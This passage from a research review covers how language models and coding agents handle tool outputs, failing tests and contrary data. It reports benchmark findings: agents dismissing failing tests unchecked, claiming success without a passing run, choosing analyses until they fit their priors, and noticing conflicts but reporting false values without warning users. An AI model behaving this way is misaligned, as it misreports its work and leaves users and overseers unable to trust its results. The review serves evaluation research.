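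The 15% is a share of errors, not of all questions. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and ignores a correct output in 15% of its errors does so on 3% of all questions. The figure may also include other kinds of mistake, such as accepting the program's result and then copying it wrongly. For this count, the auditing model was instructed to check whether the program's result was correct, but not why the final answer differed from it.

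The prompt for the two SimpleTIR models tested also described the program's output as "only auxiliary" and said they could choose whether to believe it. Training may have contributed as well. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) trained another of the tested models, Effective TIR-7B, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't directly indicate whether the model was right to follow a particular output.

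### Using the model's confidence in its code

Xu and colleagues propose a remedy called Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration (ATTC), which requires no further training. It works in three steps:

1. When the model has written a program, the software pauses generation and extracts the code.
2. The software calculates the model's confidence in the code, C.
3. If C is at least 0.96, the software inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning, in the first person, expressing great confidence in the code and telling the model to believe the result. If C is lower, the inserted sentence expresses no confidence and suggests improving the code or reconsidering the reasoning.

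The confidence score is a geometric mean:

C = (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the program, and mᵢ is the highest probability the model gave to any token at position i. C measures the model's confidence in the program rather than in its output. Xu and colleagues argue that a model writes code less confidently when the reasoning before it is incomplete. In support, they found that C rose roughly in line with the marks a separate grading model gave that reasoning.

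Suppose a program has 100 tokens, and the model's top choice has a probability of 0.5 at a few uncertain positions and 0.999 elsewhere. With five uncertain positions, C is 0.965 and the model is told to believe the result. With six, C is 0.958 and it is told to reconsider. In a 200-token program, six uncertain positions would give 0.978, which is above the threshold. A single uncertain choice, such as between "less than" and "less than or equal to", has little effect on the score of a long program, although it can make the output wrong.

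The table shows average accuracy in percent over five sets of mathematics problems. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Without ATTC | With ATTC | Gain (points) | Gain on the Minerva set (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL-7B | 54.8 | 60.0 | 5.2 | 10.3 |
| Effective TIR-7B | 55.5 | 61.2 | 5.7 | 11.8 |
| VerlTool-7B | 54.2 | 58.3 | 4.1 | 12.5 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 56.3 | 61.3 | 5.0 | 16.6 |
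| ReTool-32B | 61.7 | 69.2 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| SimpleTIR-32B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| ReTool-4B | 32.0 | 37.4 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| DemyAgent-4B | 51.1 | 55.2 | 4.1 | 5.1 |

All eight models improved, by 4.1 to 7.5 points, but the gains were uneven. For the four 7B models, one test set, Minerva, accounts for about 40% to 66% of the average gain. The largest gain, for ReTool-32B, comes mostly from two small sets of 30 and 40 problems, where it gave about nine more correct answers.

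Accuracy fell when the threshold was so low that the model was told to believe every result, and also when it was so high that the model was told to reconsider every time. Thresholds from 0.93 to 0.98 all worked well. The benefit therefore depends on separating better programs from worse ones, not just on encouraging the model to use its tool.

ATTC made "Tool Ignored" much less common but did not eliminate it, because models did not always follow the inserted sentence. It also reduced average token use by 5% to 11% in the four models for which the paper reports efficiency. The study covers only open models with up to 32 billion parameters and only one tool, code. Lookups would need a different measure, since a model can write a database query with complete confidence and still receive an outdated row.

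### Lookups that contradict a likely memory

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested lookups in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 tasks, the model needed a tool, which returned an invented value that differed from the one a model would probably remember. In an example from the grading instructions, the tool returns a share price of $247.83, while the training data suggest about $180. Another 250 tasks asked for general knowledge and required no tool.

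Each model first chose whether to call a tool. If it did, it received the result and had to write its answer without further calls. A rule-based program and two language models then classified the response by majority vote. The table shows seven of the 19 models in the main comparison. All figures are percentages, and the third column of figures is recalculated from the first two.

| Model | Skipped the call | Ignored the result | Ignored the result, as a share of calls made | Called a tool when none was needed |
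|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.2 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5 | 5.1 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.2 | 11.2 | 14.7 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6 | 30.4 | 38.3 | 98.4 |

Seventeen of the 19 models ignored the tool's result in 0.7% to 5.5% of the tasks that required a tool. The two Llama models fell outside this range, and they also called tools on most of the questions that didn't need them. A model that readily calls tools may therefore still ignore the results.

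Skipped calls, at about 12% to 29%, outnumbered ignored results in every model except Llama 3.1 8B, usually by a wide margin. Examining only what models do with tool results would therefore miss most of these failures. A skipped call does not always mean that the model relied on its memory, because the category also includes refusals and calls written as ordinary text, which the software never ran. Two further models, left out of the main comparison, made no valid calls, yet some of their answers named a tool as the source of plausible-looking figures. The software that reads tool calls may have been partly responsible for the lack of valid calls in one of them.

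The benchmark also doesn't establish that the models had the supposed prior. Soni uses "memorized prior" to describe the task design and did not first ask each model for its closed-book answer, so some models may have had no prior. The category of ignored results also includes empty and generic answers. The rates could therefore be higher or lower than the rate at which these models discard a tool result in favor of a contrary memory.

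Models ignored tool results most often in finance, although the prompt there told them that the tool's value was the truth even if it contradicted their training. By the rule-based program's count, the median rate across the 17 models other than Llama was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models remember plausible values for share prices and similar figures, which compete with the tool's. Grading may explain part of the difference, because the rule-based program can mark a correct paraphrase as a failure and the three graders agreed least often in finance.

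### A correct rating that the model later replaced

A model can also discard a result after the software has passed it on correctly. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to combine the results of medical trials. In one stage, a program normally applies rules about the confidence interval and the amount of data to rate how far imprecision weakens the evidence. In one test, the researchers removed the system's explicit task instructions, and the model called a calculator on its own initiative once in each of eight reviews.

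All eight calls had the right inputs and returned the right label. The model received the labels in its later prompts but replaced four with wrong ones in its final output. In a review of stroke patients returning to hospital, it changed "serious" to "not serious" because the confidence interval excluded the value for no effect. It had in effect repeated the calculator's work with half of the rules, leaving out the one about the amount of data.

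This case is useful, but four out of eight is not an error rate, because the calls come from a single run of a deliberately weakened system and the model chose when to make them. It is also unclear whether the model had a prior in the strict sense, since it may have arrived at the competing label only after the calculator returned its result.

### When distrust is right

An interpreter rarely makes arithmetic mistakes, but it runs whatever program the model gives it. If the model counts from 1 to 99 when the problem says 1 to 100, the interpreter will correctly compute the wrong problem's answer. Bai and colleagues found that code that runs but contains flawed logic can lower a model's performance. Code that fails to run can still lead to a correct solution, because the failure prompts the model to reflect and revise. A method that encourages models to trust tool results, such as ATTC, therefore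 has to avoid encouraging them to trust the output of flawed programs.

A calculation shows how far a model should trust its own program. Suppose the model attempts 1,000 problems and misreads 100, so that its reasoning and its program give the same wrong answer on those. On the other 900, its reasoning contains a mistake 15% of the time and its program contains a bug 5% of the time, independently.

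| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Both give the right answer | 727 |
| Only the program is right | 128 |
| Only the reasoning is right | 38 |
| Both contain separate errors | 7 |
| Both share the same misreading | 100 |

If separate errors always produce different answers, the program and the reasoning disagree on 173 problems. The program is right in 74% of those cases and the reasoning in 22%. A model that had to choose without further checks should follow the program, but it would still be wrong about a quarter of the time. Checking whether the two agree would not catch the errors on the 100 misread problems, and neither would running the same program again.

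An output can be wrong because the interpreter miscalculated or because the program does not answer the question. Usually only the second possibility is worth much time to check, unless someone may have corrupted the interpreter's output. Similarly, a failing test can reflect a fault in the code or in the test itself.

Li, Tang and colleagues found that models often rechecked Python's arithmetic by hand, a habit they call "code result distrust". For their training data, they manually inserted remarks at suitable points in 30 worked solutions, some telling the model to use Python for tedious calculations and others telling it not to doubt Python's accuracy. They kept the model's checks of whether the code's logic was correct.

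After further training on solutions filtered for the same habits, their 32-billion-parameter model averaged 81.3% on five test sets. A comparison model, trained only to use code more, scored 81.8% but needed far more text. On one competition set, the first model used 40% to 50% fewer tokens for comparable accuracy. Rechecking the arithmetic therefore seems to have slowed these models more than it reduced their accuracy, although part of the token saving came from turning to code earlier.

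Models can also rely too heavily on correct outputs. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) gave seven models competition problems for which Python was helpful but not sufficient. Access to an interpreter raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%, and the largest gain was 19.3 points. But some solutions replaced the required argument with a numerical search. When both versions of a model reached the right answer, a judging model preferred the reasoning of the version without the interpreter in 52.4% of comparisons on average. The difference is small, and for two of the seven models the judge more often preferred the version with the interpreter. In the distance problem, a search over many values of x could return 17 without showing that no other point is closer. A model would be right to keep reasoning after such an output, provided it was looking for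 a proof and did not go back to 18.

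## Failing tests and contrary data that agents explain away

Coding agents usually test their work before they hand it in. By then the agent has a prior belief that its code is right, and a failing test contradicts it. The agent can't assume its code is at fault, because many software projects contain tests that were already failing before the agent's changes, and agents sometimes write tests with the wrong expected result. Two studies from late 2026 compared agents' own test results with results from tests the agents never saw.

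### How often agents dismiss a failing test

In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten coding agents 73 software features to build, taken from the histories of 53 open-source projects. Each feature arrived in 2 to 10 stages, and every stage extended the agent's own earlier code. After each stage, hidden tests checked both new and existing behavior. The agents continued in the same session without learning the results.

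The ten agents ended 367 stages, about 14% of the total, with a failing test of their own. In 321 of these stages (87%), the agent said the failure was unrelated to its change or had existed beforehand. A simple way to check this is to run the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but the agents did so in only 23 of the 321 cases. Three language models labeled the dismissals by majority vote, and a researcher who labeled a sample without seeing their labels agreed with them in 41 of 44 cases.

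Some of the unchecked dismissals may have been correct. When a stage ended with a failing self-test, the code still passed the hidden tests of new behavior 45.2% of the time, compared with 52.7% when it ended with a passing one. The agents' own tests, whether they passed or failed, were therefore poor predictors of the hidden test results. These rates don't show whether any particular dismissal was correct, since the failing test may have covered older behavior.

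Even the check on the starting code can mislead, because that code includes the agent's earlier work, and a failure that "already existed" may be the agent's own mistake. Wang and colleagues traced 72.9% of failed later stages at least partly to mistakes inherited from earlier stages.

Dismissed tests also account for only a small part of the failures, since most failed stages ended with no failing self-test to dismiss. The agents' code failed the hidden tests of new behavior in 1,304 stages. Judging by the published rates, about 200 of these ended with a failing self-test and about 920 with a passing one.

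Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found a similar imbalance over longer sequences. They built 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent receives each request in a fresh conversation and works on the code left by the previous request. Hidden tests check every submission, again without feedback. The ten agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains. For 59% of the submissions that failed their request's hidden tests, the agent had run its own tests beforehand and they had all passed.

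To find out what agents had seen before submitting, the researchers sampled 300 failed and 300 accepted submissions from earlier runs of five models. In those runs, one conversation covered the whole chain and ended at the first failure. The researchers searched the commands and test output with fixed text-matching rules. In at least 43 of the 300 failed submissions (14%), the agent's own output had named a test that later failed in the hidden grading, and the last mention of that test still reported a failure. The true number could be higher, because agents often print only a summary of their test results. The count doesn't cover why the agents submitted anyway or whether they gave a reason.

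### When the test is wrong

An agent can correctly reject a failing test and still submit broken code. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a run in which MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a regular expression (a text-search pattern) to find dates in log lines that also contained an IP address with no letter or digit directly beside it.

In one round of MiniMax-M2.5's own tests, 32 passed and one failed. The model had expected no match when a space came before the address, but the pattern found the date. It decided that this expectation was wrong because a space is neither a letter nor a digit. It applied the same reasoning to dashes and corrected its expectations, and all 39 tests passed in the next round.

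That dismissal looks justified, since the model checked the expectation against the task's rule. The pattern failed external grading for a different reason. It found a date only if the date came after the address, which the task did not require. The address came first in all the tests that the paper reproduces from this run, so none of them could expose the mistake. In another run, a second model reviewed the work and tried a line with the date first. The pattern found nothing, and MiniMax-M2.5 then repaired it and passed.

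Cuadron and Gupta describe the opposite mistake, in which an agent relied on tests that it should have rejected. Claude Fable 5 was extending lkml, a Python library, through a chain of requests. The second request asked for output in which a name was followed directly by a space and an opening brace, but two of the project's older tests still expected a colon after the name. Fable 5 received the fourth request in a conversation that did not include the second. It saw the two tests fail and confirmed that they also failed on the code it had received. It then added the colon to make all the tests pass, which broke the behavior that the second and third requests had specified.

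Fable 5 correctly concluded that the failure predated the fourth request. But the check could only show when the failure began, and the agent also needed to know whether the code or the test was out of date. It trusted the outdated tests and accepted their false result, even though the code was correct.

### Justified dismissal, unchecked dismissal and false reporting

These cases involve different faults, which call for different remedies.

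| Response to a failing test | What the agent has to go on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justified dismissal | Evidence that the test is wrong or that its change did not cause the failure | The regular expression and the leading space |
| Unchecked dismissal | A plausible explanation that it has not tested | Most of the 321 dismissals found by Wang and colleagues |
| False reporting | A failing result that it omits or describes as a pass | A report that all tests pass when one still fails |

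The two benchmark studies provide little evidence about false reporting. In the sample of 300 failed submissions, agents claimed success in 238, and 184 of those claims followed a passing final test run. The other 54 claims (18% of the sample) were made without a clearly passing final run. However, agents also claimed success without one in 20% of the accepted submissions, where the work was correct. Such claims may overstate what the agent had verified, but they are not evidence of deception.

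An agent can also disclose what it has dismissed. In another of Cuadron and Gupta's cases, GPT-5.6 reported that 152 tests passed, excluding two failures that it called preexisting and unrelated. A user who read this could investigate them. The submission was still wrong because it broke behavior from an earlier request, which the visible tests didn't cover.

Cuadron and Gupta also tested how agents respond to outside evidence that their code is wrong. After a failed submission, they told the agent only that external verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. Five models repaired between 29% and 45% of their mistakes. One round of feedback that named the failing tests helped about as much as three rounds that didn't.

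They then rejected some correct submissions from GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra at random. The code still worked after about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds that followed. The bare rejection message may have done little harm because, unlike lkml's outdated tests, it gave the agent no specific false expectation to adopt.

### Measuring whether an answer depends on the data

Data analysis rarely gives an agent a signal as clear as a failing test. After loading a dataset and running some calculations, the agent may reach the expected conclusion whatever the data contain. Benchmarks often score only the final answer against a fixed key. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, argue that a single run scored this way can't show where a correct answer came from.

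Their proof starts with two agents that run the same code on the same data and give the same correct answer. If the data had supported a different answer, one agent would have changed its answer and the other would have kept it. Their records on the original data are identical, so a grader that sees only those records must give both the same score, even if it reads every step. To tell the agents apart, someone has to change the data and run them again.

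Zhang and Li therefore made several versions of each dataset, without changing the question or the prompt:

| Version | Example of the edit | How an answer based on the data should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence kept | Reorder the cells and genes, and rename the samples | Stay the same |
| Evidence withdrawn | Delete the gene that supports the answer | Change, or come with a statement that the data can't decide |
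| Evidence reversed | Swap the values of two genes | Switch to the answer that the data now support |

For each question, the researchers chose in advance a statistic that determines which answer the data support, and they recalculated it on every edited file. They also removed traces of the edits. During development, one agent had discovered a swap from a file name stored inside a compressed file.

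They then define *evidence-grounded accuracy* as

EGA = P[a(E) = c, and (a(W) ≠ a(E) or the agent flags W), and a(R) = c′]

Here a(E), a(W) and a(R) are the agent's answers on the original, withdrawn and reversed data. The benchmark's correct answer is c, and c′ is the answer that the reversed data support. "Flags W" means the agent says that the withdrawn data do not support an answer. A correct answer on the original data counts only if the agent also reacts when the data are withdrawn and answers c′ when they are reversed.

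The main test used 18 questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. The questions came from the BAISBench benchmark, where 22 of the 193 questions could be decided by a single statistic. Zhang and Li dropped four of those 22 because the original data didn't support the official answer. The agents in the table ran three times on each version, with no web access.

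| Agent's model | Correct with the data (%) | Correct without the data (%) | Followed reversed evidence (%) | Evidence-grounded accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |

The three Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% with only the question and its background, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. When the researchers reversed the evidence, the agents changed their answers to match in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Edits that left the evidence intact changed answers no more often than rerunning the agent did.

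Haiku 4.5 had the lowest ordinary accuracy and the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from cases where it changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn but didn't mention that anything was missing. A stricter version of the measure requires the agent to say explicitly that something is missing, and all the agents scored between 17% and 28% on it.

### The deleted PECAM1 gene

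One of the 18 questions asks which gene was used to identify endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the official answer is PECAM1. The statistic for this question is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells. PECAM1 scores highest in the original data.

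For the withdrawn version, Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the dataset. For the reversed version, they swapped its values with those of PAX7 in every cell, so that PAX7 scored highest. On the original data, all 16 runs of this question gave PECAM1, including one by Biomni, a biomedical agent running on Sonnet 5.

| Runs | Answer after deletion | Answer after the swap | Evidence-grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
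| Haiku 4.5 (3) | PECAM1, flagged as unsupported | PAX7 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (2) | PECAM1, with "partial support" | PAX7 | No |
| Opus 5.5 (3), Sonnet 5 (3), GPT-5.6 Sol (3), GPT-5.6 Terra (1), Biomni (1) | PECAM1, with "partial support" | PECAM1 | No |

Ordinary accuracy on this question was 100%, but evidence-grounded accuracy was 19% (3 of 16). After the deletion, Opus 5.5 observed that PECAM1 was missing from the gene list but still chose it as "the only option left".

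Choosing PECAM1 was still reasonable because the agent had to pick one of four genes, the other three are well-known markers of different cells, and the question was about what a real study used. The agent's mistake was that it said the data partly supported this choice when the data no longer contained the gene.

Keeping PECAM1 after the swap can also be rational. Suppose one dataset in 100 has its labels swapped, and PAX7 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the right marker. Out of 100,000 datasets, about 1,000 would favor PAX7 because of bad labels and about 100 because it is the right marker. An analyst should therefore give PAX7 only about a 9% chance. Evidence-grounded accuracy measures whether the answer depends on the supplied data, and such an answer may not be the most probable one.

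This defense doesn't apply to most of the results. An analyst who suspects bad labels should report the problem, but in most runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict. The Claude agents also had little reason to suspect an error when a reversal looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, yet they followed those reversals in only 67% of runs.

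### Hiding the gene names

Zhang and Li replaced each gene name in ten of the questions with a meaningless code to test whether prior knowledge was competing with the data. They used the same codes in the data, the question, the options and the background.

| Claude agents on ten questions | Real names (%) | Codes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the data | 87 | 27 |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58 | 93 |
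| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39 | 69 |
| Credit for the original answer after withdrawal | 79 | 52 |

Accuracy with the data hardly changed, so the agents could do the analysis without recognizing the genes. This is good evidence that their knowledge of the genes had kept them from following the reversed data. But an agent that sees only a code also can't notice that a muscle gene is behaving like a blood-vessel gene, which would be a legitimate reason to distrust the dataset. The rise from 58% to 93% may therefore reflect the removal of some justified suspicion as well as unjustified reliance on memory.

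The sample is small, and two of the 18 questions allowed a second defensible analysis. Without those two, the Claude agents followed reversed evidence 65% of the time instead of 61%.

Scoring can also reward agents for ignoring data. When Zhang and Li graded the runs with reversed data against the original answer key, as a benchmark would, a run that followed the data scored below one that ignored them nearly nine times out of ten. Language models acting as judges also favored the runs that ignored the data, until the researchers told them to grade whether the evidence supported the answer. Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" more than halved the credit agents received when data were withdrawn, without lowering their accuracy on intact data. The option didn't help with reversed data, which do support an answer.

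### Priors that shape the analysis

In the gene questions, one statistic determined what the data supported. Many real datasets allow several reasonable analyses, so an agent's prior can also affect the result through the choice of analysis. Yang (2026) tested this in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* by giving agents identical numbers under different descriptions.

Yang first measured each agent's priors without showing it any data. In each of three fields, the agent compared pairs of propositions and chose the more likely one, over 162 comparisons with varied wording and order. A standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts these choices into a strength for each proposition. If two strengths differ by 1 on its logarithmic scale, the agent should choose the stronger proposition about 73% of the time. The agents' priors ran as follows:

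| Field | Less likely | Neutral description | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: what causes throat (pharyngeal) cancer | COVID-19 vaccination | Exposure X | Alcohol |
| Elections: where someone manipulated the 2024 vote | United States | Country X | Venezuela |
| Geopolitics: who would win decisively in 2028 | China against Taiwan | State A against island B | Turkey against Cyprus |

The agents then analyzed synthetic datasets that were the same under all three descriptions. Yang tested four agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each agent analyzed ten datasets per field, five times under each description, for a total of 1,800 runs across the four agents. Each agent wrote its own code, chose its own methods, and gave a yes-or-no conclusion and a numerical estimate.

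In all three fields, agents answered "yes" most often under the description they had considered likely, less often under the neutral one, and least often under the one they had considered unlikely. The numerical estimates followed the same order. The correct answer was "yes" in all of these datasets, so an agent that said "no" because of its prior had discarded a correct result. An agent that said "yes" about alcohol may have been right partly because its prior happened to agree.

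An agent can rationally draw different conclusions from the same data if its priors differ. Suppose a dataset is five times as likely if an exposure causes cancer as if it does not. By Bayes' rule, an agent that starts out 90% confident that alcohol causes cancer should end at about 98%, while one that starts out 5% confident that vaccination does should end at about 21%. It would then be reasonable to answer "yes" for alcohol and "no" for vaccination. But a user who asks what a dataset shows may want the evidence on its own, and can't easily remove a prior that the agent never disclosed.

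Yang uses *motivated reasoning* differently, to mean selectively searching for or using evidence to support a favored conclusion. The medical data were designed to reveal this. Adjusting for patients' characteristics before the exposure gives the correct odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9, meaning that exposure nearly doubles the odds of cancer. Also adjusting for later medical visits and medication weakens the apparent effect and can make it disappear. The visits happen at the same time whether the exposure is labeled "alcohol" or "vaccination", so the label alone is a poor reason to treat the visits differently.

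Yang built a second set of medical data in which the exposure has no effect and the same adjustment creates a false effect. An agent with a fixed view of the method would treat later visits the same way in both sets, while an agent that chose its method by the result would tend to include them only when they helped its preferred conclusion.

The records of the agents' work contain some evidence of such selection. Under certain descriptions, some agents ran more analyses, chose different statistical models or used evidence selectively until the evidence supported the conclusion they had favored. The pattern was clearest in medicine and weaker for elections and geopolitics. Yang therefore describes the evidence for motivated reasoning as suggestive and the evidence that conclusions follow priors as strong.

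An agent is right to check a surprising result more carefully, because it is more likely to come from a mistake. The bias comes from stopping as soon as an analysis gives the expected answer. Suppose an agent expects no effect, and each of three reasonable analyses has an independent 30% chance of finding none. If the agent keeps trying analyses until one finds no effect, its chance of getting that answer rises from 30% to 66%. Real analyses of one dataset overlap, so the increase would usually be smaller.

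In two further versions of the medical task, Yang stated more clearly which effect the agent should estimate and stressed that the visits and medication came after the exposure. This left the agents less freedom to choose a method and reduced the differences between descriptions, but did not remove them.

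## False tool results that models accept over their own correct answers

The agents in the last two sections often kept a wrong answer after a tool or dataset contradicted it. Models also make the opposite mistake, giving up a correct answer because a tool returns a false one. Yang and colleagues studied this by tampering with the output of three tools and testing 14 models on each.

### How the researchers corrupted the tools

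In each test the agent called a working tool, and software then changed the part of the output that bore on the answer.

| Tool | Task | Plausible false value | Other false values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 418 factual questions | A value that was once true or is easily confused with the answer, such as Olaf Scholz as Germany's current chancellor | The answer to an unrelated question ("11" as the chancellor), or an invented name or absurd number (54543 instead of the year 1971) |
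| Sub-agent, a second model that reports on a document | Summaries of 45 papers and novels | A false main claim, such as that the paper introducing the transformer used convolution instead of attention | A correct summary with one false claim added |
| Code executor | 300 one-step arithmetic problems | The output multiplied or divided by up to 2 | The output multiplied or divided by about 2 to 101 |

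The table gives averages over the 14 models in percent. Override rates again cover only questions a model could answer alone.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate, plausible value | Override rate, plausible value | Override rate, other values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 | 6.6 (unrelated), 26.8 (invented or absurd) |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 19.9 |
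| Code executor | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 | 22.7 |

In web search, models abandoned their correct answers for invented or absurd values about four times as often as for unrelated ones. An unrelated answer is often the wrong type, such as a number when the question asks for a person, whereas an invented name at least fits the question.

In the search test, the software rewrote every relevant result to support the false value and even removed the right answer from web addresses, so an agent that searched again would find more pages that agreed with one another and contradicted its memory. For a fact that may have changed since training, such as who is chancellor, the agent could reasonably have concluded that its memory was out of date.

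That defense doesn't work for facts that cannot change. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. After seeing the altered results, several answered Albert II, a monkey that reached space in 1949 but never orbited. The override rate was 54% for facts that never change and 56% for fast-changing ones. The adoption rate differed more, at 60% and 77%, because models knew fewer of the fast-changing answers without a tool.

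Four stronger models did somewhat better on a sample of 90 search questions:

| Model | Saw the planted value (%) | Adoption rate (%) | Override rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.3 | 52.0 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.0 | 59.3 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.2 | 49.2 | 40.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 100.0 | 48.9 | 34.9 |

These override rates are imprecise. Each relies on a single run without the tool, and the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5 is 14% to 55%. Claude Sonnet 5 has a higher adoption rate than Grok 4.6, but over all runs, including those without the planted value, it gave the false answer less often (about 36% of the time, compared with about 49%).

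### Errors that are easy to spot

For half of the arithmetic problems, the software also reversed the output's sign. On problems they could solve alone, models adopted 50.9% of the plausible-sized false values with the right sign and 15.5% of those with the wrong sign. The 33.5% average therefore depends on how many obvious errors the researchers included. Gemini 3.7 Flash never adopted a value with the wrong sign, but GPT-5.4-nano did so 44% of the time.

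Models also resisted more when they could easily check the result. The override rate was 13% for addition and 58% for logarithms.

Override rates varied just as widely on more realistic tasks. On word problems with large numbers, where the false result always had the correct sign, the rate averaged 21% over seven models. It reached 92% when an agent answered four-option questions about a long document after receiving a sub-agent's false report on it. Some of the agents' original correct answers in that test were probably guesses, because the models averaged only 40% accuracy without the report.

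### The same value from a tool and from a user

In the test mentioned earlier, Yang and colleagues presented the same false content to six of the models in three ways. The table gives adoption rates in percent.

| Content | Tool result | From the user | Under a context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4 | 77.4 | 82.7 |
| Sub-agent summaries | 39.0 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Code output | 40.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

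The models solved about 97% of the arithmetic problems when the user supplied a correct number, compared with 86% when they had no number, so they didn't ignore the user's numbers. They apparently checked each number and could usually tell whether it was right.

The researchers point out that the three conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool and in how the interaction was structured, so the comparison doesn't establish that models trust code more than people. With the code executor, the model wrote a program and read its output, while in the other two conditions it received a finished number. The prompt for the code executor also told the model to use the tool to solve the problem, so some models may have understood their task as reporting whatever the program printed.

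### Doubts that don't reach the user

Agents often behaved as if they had noticed a problem. Nearly every model called the code executor more often when its output was false than when it was correct. Rerunning the calculation could not help, because the software applied the same factor to every number the program printed. Printing the result of 1 + 1 would therefore have exposed the fault.

The models' reasoning provides more direct evidence. In runs where the two Qwen3 thinking models adopted false code output, their final reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time. It contained the correct value 73% and 64% of the time, yet the models still reported the false one. The conflict label also covered remarks about rounding or formatting, so not every mention was a doubt about the value. GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning mentioned a conflict only 4% of the time, but OpenAI provides summaries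 of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, and the summaries may have left out other mentions.

In three open models, a simple classifier could almost perfectly separate accepted false outputs from accepted correct ones using the model's internal activations just after the tool returned. This shows that the activations contained information about whether the output was correct, but not that the model used it.

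Across web search and the code executor, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a false value included a warning to the user. Most of the warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer 30B, which included one in 53% of the web search answers in which it adopted a false value. Excluding that model, the overall rate was 1.5%. The models had to put just the answer on the final line, but they could have written a warning above it.

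### When a misleading tool is worse than no tool

An override rate doesn't show whether the agent would have done better without the tool. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Don't Blindly Trust It* by having the tool return faithful evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence, while keeping the agent's prompt, available actions and step limit the same.

The tasks come from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several pages, FEVER, which involves judging whether evidence supports a claim, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HotpotQA scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and the other scores are accuracies. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of tasks on which the tool would have to mislead the agent before the agent did better, on average, without it.

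| Model and task | Faithful | No evidence | Misleading | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FEVER | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K with a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

Misleading evidence was worse than no evidence in every case. But the break-even shares of misleading results are high, so even a fairly unreliable search tool would have been worth having. The share is lowest for GPT-4o, which could answer many of the HotpotQA questions from memory and so had the most correct answers to lose.

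These results include any harm from bad evidence, not just cases where the model adopted a false answer. In the main retrieval tests, the misleading evidence was paragraphs from the wrong pages, which didn't necessarily suggest any particular answer. GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 steps when it received them, so it may often have run out of steps while still searching. The calculator test is closer to the experiments by Yang and colleagues because the calculator returned a specific wrong number, usually about 10% off, and repeated it on every request.

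The harm also depended on whether the agent could recover through later searches. When Qwen2.5-7B received passages that were on related topics but lacked the needed evidence, it scored 9.5, still below its 22.3 with no evidence. When the first search was misleading but later searches worked, it scored 39.1. An agent with a second, working source is therefore much better able to recover than the agents in most corruption experiments.

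Expressions of doubt were again a poor predictor of whether a model would resist false results. Qwen2.5-7B hedged more in the first step of runs that later failed than in those that succeeded. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an agent can sound doubtful about evidence and still follow it.

### A detector that denies a visible object

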